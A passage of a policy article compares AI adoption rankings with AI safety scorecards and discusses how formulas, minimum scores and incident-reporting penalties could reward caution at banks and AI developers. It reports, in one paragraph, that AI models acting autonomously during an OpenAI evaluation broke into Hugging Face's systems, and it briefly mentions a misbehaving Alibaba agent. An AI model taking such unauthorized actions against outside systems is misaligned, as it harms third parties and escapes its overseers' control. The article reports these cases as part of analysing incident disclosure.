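|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Evident | Fortune, with ETR | Cisco | Future of Life Institute | Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere |
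| Who pays | Financial firms buy Evident's research and benchmarking | ServiceNow, as sponsor | Cisco, which sells network equipment | The institute, a nonprofit | Academic project |
| Data source | Public information | Survey of technology leaders | Anonymous survey of executives | Public evidence and a company survey | Developers' reports and public information |
| What raises the score | AI staff, patents, disclosed use cases | Returns, agents in production, rivals' good opinion | Fuller deployment | Testing, safeguards, openness | Disclosure |
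| What lowers it | Losing staff, saying less | Weak returns, rivals' doubts | Partial or no deployment | Harm, missing tests, weak commitments | Silence |
| Does delay help? | No, small loss (inferred) | No, probable loss (inferred) | Only if the company finishes safeguards (inferred) | Yes, if reviewers see the extra tests (inferred) | Slightly, if the developer publishes the tests (inferred) |
| Do incidents count? | Apparently not (inferred) | Only through rivals' opinions (inferred) | Apparently not (inferred) | Yes, along with the response (stated) | Disclosing misuse earns a point (stated) |

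### Alphabet and Meta in both kinds of ranking

A few American companies both use AI on a large scale and build it, so they turn up in both kinds of ranking.

| Company | Fortune 2025 | Fortune 2026 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 1st | 2nd | C (Google DeepMind) | 41 |
| Amazon | 8th | 4th | Not graded | 39 |
| Meta | Listed, outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | D+ | 31 |

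Alphabet led Fortune's first list, and *AI came from tech* (Kell, 2025) names Meta among the other technology giants on it. Their safety grades, a C and a D+, don't contradict their places on the list, because Fortune measures how effectively a company uses AI in its business, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judge how safely a company builds AI models.

Fortune ranks the whole of Alphabet, which has nearly 199,000 employees, while the institute grades only Google DeepMind, the part that develops Alphabet's leading models. Both consider "governance", but Fortune asks competitors for their impressions of it, and a technology chief at another company is unlikely to know who could stop a launch at Google DeepMind. The institute's reviewers looked into this and found it unclear which body there could halt a deployment independently of Google DeepMind's executives.

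Using AI and building it are hard to separate in practice. When ServiceNow announced Alphabet's first place, it praised the company for investing over $85 billion to expand its infrastructure and products such as Gemini 2.5. Much of that investment goes toward building AI, and the technology leaders who voted may also have considered this. Meta uses its own models in its apps, so if one of its chatbots harms a teenager, the company has failed both as a developer and as a user of AI.

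The same delay could therefore raise a company in one ranking and lower it in the other. If Google DeepMind held back its next Gemini model for six months of outside testing, its Risk Assessment grade might rise, but technology leaders at other companies might decide that Alphabet was falling behind and vote for Nvidia or Microsoft. Alphabet's managers would probably worry much more about customers and investors than about either ranking, but the Fortune vote would add slightly to the pressure to launch.

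### Disclosure, testing and promises to stop

All of these rankings except Cisco's anonymous survey depend to some extent on what companies choose to make public, including Fortune's peer votes. If the invented bank and developer didn't explain why they were waiting, the people scoring them would see little more than a missing product. A careful company with a secretive legal department has this problem with both adoption indices and safety scorecards.

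Adoption indices and safety scorecards differ most in how they treat testing. Evident counts the people who test, whereas the institute's reviewers look at which tests a developer ran and who ran them. Evident's published indicator groups also don't cover the safety record of a bank's suppliers. Evident found that Anthropic was the leading AI vendor to banks in the first quarter of 2026. If a bank replaced Anthropic's model with one from a developer that got an F for safety, its Evident score would apparently stay the same, judging by the published method.

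The published methods of the adoption indices don't mention promises to stop, such as a bank's commitment to switch off a lending model if its error rate passes a set limit. Safety reviewers do examine such promises, but the promises have become vaguer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But each would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under the same verifiable terms. The proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. None of these proposals would have applied to the invented developer, which waited while its rivals carried on.

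## What a ranking that rewarded caution would require

Suppose a ranking scores companies on how much AI they have deployed and on their controls, meaning their tests, limits and monitoring. Firm A scores 90 on deployment and 20 on controls, while Firm B scores 60 on both. If controls have a weight of 10%, the weight Evident gives to Transparency, A wins by 83 to 60. The weight w at which B draws level comes from

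90 × (1 − w) + 20 × w = 60

so w = 3/7, or about 43%.

A publisher could give controls a very large weight, but then a firm that uses no AI could rank first. Firm C has excellent policies but no AI, so it scores 90 on controls and 0 on deployment. If controls count for more than two thirds of the total, C comes first.

### Changing the formula

A geometric mean multiplies the parts instead of adding them. With two equally weighted parts, it is the square root of their product. A gets √(90 × 20) = 42, B gets 60 and C gets 0.

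| Formula | Weight of controls | Firm A (90, 20) | Firm B (60, 60) | Firm C (0, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 10% | 83 | 60 | 9 |
| Weighted average | 43% | 60 | 60 | 39 |
| Weighted average | 50% | 55 | 60 | 45 |
| Geometric mean | 10% | 77 | 60 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 50% | 42 | 60 | 0 |
| Lowest score only | n/a | 20 | 60 | 0 |

The geometric mean only partly explains B's win, because B also wins under a plain average with equal weights. If controls keep a weight of 10%, A still wins under the geometric mean. For B to win, controls must count for about 27%, which is less than the 43% needed under a plain average but far more than they would count for in most adoption indices.

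The geometric mean makes a bigger difference to what A should do next. At equal weights, one more point on controls adds about 1.05 to A's total, while one more on deployment adds only 0.24. The OECD likewise notes that countries have more reason to fix their weakest areas under this formula, and that countries with low scores prefer the ordinary average.

The Human Development Index, which ranks countries on health, education and income, switched to a geometric mean in 2010. UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a 1% fall in any of the three parts now has the same effect on the total. Pinar (2021) argues in *Choquet-Integral Aggregation Method to Aggregate Social Indicators to Account for Interactions* that even this formula doesn't penalise lopsided results enough.

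If a publisher scores companies relative to one another and gives the lowest company on each part a 0, the bank with the weakest controls gets a total of 0, even if its controls are quite good. The UN agency avoids this by fixing the bottom of each scale in advance, for example at 20 years for life expectancy. An AI index would need a similar fixed point, such as having no controls.

The formula also penalizes low deployment as much as weak controls. A bank with 20 on deployment and 90 on controls gets 42, the same as A. That may suit an index of successful adoption, but not one of caution, because a bank that uses a little AI carefully poses little risk. A publisher interested only in caution should leave deployment out, or print the two scores separately without a total.

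### Minimum scores in car safety

Euro NCAP, which tests new cars sold in Europe and awards them up to five stars, uses minimum scores. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides safety into four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and help after a crash. A car needs at least 80% in every stage for five stars, 70% for four, and so on down to 40% for one. Euro NCAP also weights the stages, but only to pick the best cars of the year. Under the same thresholds, Firm B would get three stars and Firms A and C none.

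The rules allow some flexibility. Two of the stages have lower thresholds in 2026 and 2027 to give carmakers time to adapt. Up to five surplus points can also move between neighbouring stages, except the last. Other rules are stricter than the thresholds. For example, a car can't earn points for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians unless it also reasonably protects those it hits. An AI index could similarly give a bank no credit for monitoring its agents unless someone can switch them off.

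The BMW iX3, for example, scored 73%, 82%, 86% and 95% in the four stages and got five stars, according to Autotouring, a Luxembourg motoring magazine. Under the full thresholds that apply from 2028, the same scores would earn four stars, because 73% is seven points below the required 80% and the car's two surplus points in crash avoidance are not enough to make up the difference.

The iX3's 86% for crash protection also includes a score of only 17% for protecting pedestrians' pelvises. Minimum scores for each stage prevent a car from offsetting a weak stage with a strong one, but not from offsetting a weakness within a stage. A bank could likewise pass a minimum for "controls" with excellent policies and hardly any monitoring.

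Minimum scores also let a small difference near a threshold change the rating. Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so a car with 79.9% misses the fifth star, while one with 80% can't earn more stars by improving further. Companies would probably concentrate on whichever area was just below a threshold. That is acceptable if the thresholds are sensible, but they would be harder to set for AI governance, which doesn't have decades of research to draw on as car safety does.

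### Credit for stopping

These formulas can reward caution only if the controls score reflects it. The most direct evidence is a documented decision to delay, limit or withdraw a system. A useful record would include a threshold set before the test, the test result, the decision and the name of whoever made it. Suppose a bank decides in March that its loan assistant may give wrong answers in no more than 2% of cases. In May a test finds 3.5%, and the head of model risk delays the launch. An index could give full credit for that delay and none for one caused by a late supplier.

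Rewarding banks for cancelling projects would invite abuse, because a bank could propose hopeless projects in order to cancel them. A safer approach is to score whether the bank followed its own limits, so that launching after a passed test scores as well as stopping after a failed one. A publisher would still have to check that the limits weren't absurdly loose. Banks also have legal reasons to keep records of failed tests private, so they might show them to an auditor but not publish them.

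Many banks may not have the records such a ranking would need. Deloitte reports that 72% of banks list less than half of their AI use cases in a central register, and a bank can't easily document the withdrawal of a system it never listed. The 72% figure is doubtful, though. If it were right, banks would list at most 64% of their use cases on average, but Deloitte gives averages of 68% for systemically important banks (those whose failure could harm the wider financial system) and 73% for other large banks.

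### Stricter demands for riskier uses

A tool that searches the staff handbook needs less testing than one that can refuse mortgage applications. The EU's AI Act sorts uses into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. An index could borrow these levels and require, say, a score of 40 on controls for minimal-risk uses and 80 for high-risk ones.

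It would be hard to decide which level a system belongs to. Companies would have a reason to describe a credit model as only an aid to staff, and outsiders rarely know how often staff overrule it. Legal categories are also coarse. A payments agent that can empty a customer's account might fall outside the high-risk list and still deserve the stricter standard. Deloitte's survey suggests this matters, because 61% of banks monitor the risks of traditional AI throughout its life, but only 44% do so for agents.

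### Incidents relative to use

Raw incident counts put banks that use AI heavily at a disadvantage. A bank with ten incidents in 10 million AI decisions has a third the incident rate of a bank with three incidents in 1 million, but a raw count would rank it lower. To compare them fairly, a publisher needs to know how much each bank uses AI. Some banks publish such figures (Deloitte cites more than three billion client interactions for Bank of America's assistant, Erica), but the figures measure different things. An interaction might be a balance enquiry or a fraud alert. The publisher would also have to adjust for how difficult the cases were, as when comparing surgeons by their patients' death rates.

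A clean record is weak evidence of a low incident rate if a bank has used AI for few decisions. For a bank with no incidents in 100,000 decisions, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true incident rate at 3 / 100,000, or 30 per million. That is ten times the rate of the worse bank in the example. A sensible index would rate such a bank "too early to tell" instead of giving it full marks.

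### Who checks and who pays

Outsiders can see only what banks publish. FF News' *No Evidence of Responsible AI Activity* reports Evident's early finding that eight of 23 large banks had no public principles on responsible AI. Evident's co-founder Mousavizadeh said at the time that many banks were developing programmes internally but withholding the details.

Asking banks about their controls is no substitute for checking them. Deloitte surveyed 24 heads of AI governance and 111 other senior executives. None of the governance heads put their bank in the top class, but 16% of the other executives did. The governance heads also gave lower scores for controls (58 against 67) and monitoring (55 against 66). As far as the report shows, the two groups mostly worked at different banks, so some of the gap could reflect real differences between the banks. But it fits the simpler explanation that people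 who run the controls know where they fail. The governance heads gave higher scores for organisational structure (67 against 47), which they may have helped to design.

Euro NCAP has a practical way to combine a company's own data with independent checks. Carmakers may predict how well the dummies will fare in a crash test, which Euro NCAP then runs. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* (Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, 2026), the prediction counts if the measured result falls within a set tolerance, and otherwise the measured result replaces it. A carmaker therefore gains little from exaggerating its predictions.

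A bank could submit records of all its AI systems, and an auditor could examine a few at random. If the bank had misdescribed a fifth of them, a sample of five would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one misdescribed system. A sample of ten would raise that to 89%. But unlike a crash tester, who needs only a car, the auditor would need the bank's cooperation, and the system may have changed by the time the results come out.

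Someone also has to pay the auditor. If the ranked companies pay, as they do when banks buy Evident's services, the publisher has a reason to keep them happy. A foundation, a regulator or a group of investors could pay instead, though each would have its own interests. A compulsory fee that doesn't depend on rank might be fairest, but only a regulator could impose it. Independent funding wouldn't completely remove industry influence either. Ellway's paper, written on behalf of the working groups behind Euro NCAP's crash protection tests, has co-authors from Volvo and from a company that makes airbags and seat belts. Their knowledge is useful, and the makers of AI systems would probably have to help design their tests too.

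### Why penalties for incidents reward silence

An index that deducts points for reported incidents gives companies a reason not to report them. Suppose each reported incident costs five points, and an incident that a company hid costs 20 if someone discovers it. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding it costs two points on average, so silence pays. Reporting is the better choice only if

penalty for reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for hiding

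With the same 10% chance, the penalty for hiding would have to exceed 50 points.

An incident with an outside victim is likely to be discovered. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible and had acted unexpectedly during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI could hardly have relied on nobody noticing. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own computers, it alone would have decided whether to disclose the incident.

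The table compares four ways to reduce the reward for silence.

| Remedy | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score the response to an incident | A company that reports early and fixes the fault loses little | Companies may report minor incidents that make them look good and hide the serious ones |
| Penalise hidden incidents much more heavily | Silence becomes a gamble | Has little effect if nobody finds them |
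| Count only incidents recorded by courts, regulators or the press | Companies can't lower the count by declining to report | Famous companies attract more attention, and faults caught internally never appear |
| Use reports that the law requires | Every company has the same duty | The law covers only some incidents, and authorities may not publish the reports |

The Future of Life Institute already scores companies to some extent on how they respond to incidents. For example, it gave Alibaba credit for how it handled a misbehaving agent. The best approach is probably to count incidents from outside records and to use companies' own reports only to score their responses. A company would then lose no points for disclosing a fault nobody else knew about.

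### What EU law and public databases supply

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An index should not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing either.

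A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for loans. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early warning system for national authorities. The duty falls on a system's provider, so a bank that buys its credit model often would not be the one reporting. The duty was due to start in August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that a July amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged. But the amendment postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. There will probably be few reports about banks' lending models before then.

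The law also covers only serious incidents, which include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of these terms as vague. A lending model that discriminates against women might qualify, but a chatbot that gives thousands of customers the wrong interest rate might not.

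OpenAI told the AI Office as well as the public about the Hugging Face incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report in that case but may not in future ones. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, another EU law has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. All these reports go first to authorities, so they would help an index only if the authorities published them or shared totals for each company.

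Public databases are easier to use but less reliable. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects publicly reported cases, including hazards that have not yet harmed anyone. Deloitte used it to show that financial services' share of all cases rose from 1.8% in 2021 to 5.2% in 2025. Deloitte also claims in its summary that the sector had more incidents in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but in its main text it counts 247 by May, only 20% more than in the same period of 2025. That implies about 206 in the earlier period, so the claim could hold only if incidents were much rarer in the rest of that year. A publisher that ranked individual banks on such data would have to check every case.

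### Deloitte's index of AI governance

Deloitte's Trustworthy AI Governance Index, published in July 2026, comes closer to measuring banks' controls than Evident's ranking does. It has five pillars worth 20% each. The table shows the average scores from Deloitte's appendix.

| Pillar | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and policy | Whether rules exist and guide decisions | 58 |
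| Organisational structure | Who is accountable for AI risk | 50 |
| People and skills | Training and expertise | 56 |
| Procedures and controls | Checks from design to use | 61 |
| Monitoring, reporting and evaluation | Tracking systems and their risks | 61 |

Deloitte scores each answer from 1 to 5, averages the answers and converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100:

index = (average answer − 1) / 4 × 100

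Banks that score above 80 are rated "optimised", and those that score 25 or below are rated "ad hoc". The questions go well beyond published principles. One is whether checks are mandatory at each stage of a system's life. 69% of banks said they were at deployment, but only 55% said so for monitoring. Deloitte also encourages caution by advising boards to hold back further expansion if governance can't keep up.

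However, the formula lets banks offset a weak pillar with strong ones. Deloitte says that an optimised rating requires strong performance on every pillar, but a bank with 100 on four pillars and 5 on the fifth would average 81 and qualify. A minimum score for each pillar would fix this. The pillars' weights are also unclear. Averaging all the answers weights the pillars equally only if each has the same number of questions, and 41 indicators can't be divided evenly among five pillars.

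The results vary within the report. The main text puts 13% of banks in the top class and 10% in the bottom one. The appendix gives 20% and 14%, with an overall average of 61 in one place and 57 in another. Its class totals add up to 110 banks, although it says the index covers all 135. Some respondents may also work for the same bank, since 22 represent banks based in Denmark and 24 represent banks based in Sweden. These inconsistencies are reason to put little trust in the exact percentages, but they don't make the index worthless.

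Deloitte doesn't name the banks or publish their individual scores. Its index, like Cisco's survey, is more a tool for managers than a public ranking, because customers and regulators can't use it to compare banks.

#### What Deloitte tested the index against

Deloitte's main argument for better governance is that it pays. Among 87 banks, a score ten points higher on the index went with revenue growth about ten percentage points higher, which would double the average bank's growth. An effect that large is hard to believe. The standard error is half the size of the estimate, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to about 20 points. The revenue figures come from the respondents and, according to the appendix, include expected revenue for the final year. Confident executives may rate both their governance and their prospects highly.

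The appendix states many of these limits, including that the analysis doesn't show that governance causes growth. It also states that every bank in the sample had revenue below $5 billion, so the result may not hold for the very large banks that Evident ranks.

Banks with higher scores had also fully deployed AI in more business areas, about 0.65 more for every ten points. Deloitte takes this as a sign that governance speeds up deployment. It might, if staff launch AI more readily once they know the rules, but banks that use more AI also need more rules. Weak governance evidently doesn't keep staff from using AI, since 71% used it weekly at banks in both the lowest and highest classes.

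Deloitte did not test whether banks with higher scores have fewer incidents. A consultancy has an obvious reason to prefer evidence on revenue, because a bank's chief executive will more readily pay for growth than for preventing accidents. Deloitte presents the index on its consulting pages, and the 87% of banks it found could improve are potential clients. Much of its advice is sensible, but an index designed to show that governance doesn't slow innovation is poorly suited to rewarding banks that slow down.

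### When waiting does harm

A ranking that rewarded every delay would also do damage. Suppose a bank has a new fraud detector that would stop an extra £2 million of fraud a month. Testing it for six months costs £12 million in fraud that it would have prevented, much of it taken from customers. If the tests lower the chance of a serious fault, such as locking thousands of people out of their accounts, from 10% to 2%, the delay is worthwhile only if

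0.08 × harm from the fault > £12 million

which means that the fault would have to do more than £150 million of harm.

A shorter test may be better value. Suppose the bank runs the new detector alongside the old one for a month without letting it block payments, which alone lowers the chance of a fault to 4%. That month is worthwhile if a fault would do more than £33 million of harm. The other five months cost £10 million and lower the chance by only two more percentage points, so they are worthwhile only if a fault would do more than £500 million of harm.

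Some publishers already treat excessive hesitation as a failure. SAS's *AI in Banking* (2026), based on research by IDC, reports that 47% of banks either distrust AI that is reliable or trust AI that is unproven. SAS sells analytics software and gains when banks use more of it, but it is right to distinguish the two mistakes. The figure combines them, so it doesn't show which is more common. Deloitte says that a bank that hesitates too long may later rush to catch up and skip the safeguards.

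The objection is decisive against a ranking that counts months of delay, but much weaker against one that credits suitable tests and acting on the results. Under the second ranking, a bank that tested its fraud detector for a month and then launched it would score as well as one that found a fault and waited. The index could also count what customers lose to fraud per million payments, so that needless delay would show up as harm. Money is an imperfect measure, since the people who lose access to their accounts may not be the ones the detector protects.

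### Do high scores predict fewer incidents?

The decisive test of an index that claims to measure caution is whether companies with high scores go on to have fewer incidents. The OECD recommends comparing any composite score with outside facts it should be related to. Ellway and colleagues mention studies of how well car safety ratings reflect what happens on the road. No publisher of AI rankings appears to have released a comparable test.

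Researchers could take each bank's score in one year, count its incidents over the following years and estimate

log(expected incidents) = log(amount of AI use) + a + b × score + c × riskiness of the uses

If b is negative, higher scores go with fewer incidents at the same level of use and risk. A value of −0.02, for example, would mean about 18% fewer incidents for every ten points. The incidents must come after the score, because an index that deducts points for incidents would otherwise seem to predict ones it had already counted.

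Testing whether banks with higher scores have fewer incidents would take years with 50 banks. Suppose the 25 banks with the lowest scores have two recorded incidents each per year, and the other 25 have a fifth fewer. After one year, the totals would be about 50 and 40. Chance could easily produce that gap, since its standard error is √90, or about 9.5. After five years, the totals would be 250 and 200, and the gap would be more than twice its standard error. Including insurers and payments companies would shorten the wait if their incidents were similar enough to compare.

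Reporting could also distort the result. If careful banks find and disclose more of their faults, a good index might seem to predict more incidents. Researchers should therefore rely on records that banks don't control, such as court judgments, regulators' penalties and customers' complaints to an ombudsman. They should also test each part of the index separately, because KLD's bad marks predicted pollution but its good marks didn't. If staffing for model validation predicted fewer incidents and published principles predicted nothing, a publisher would have reason to give staffing more weight.
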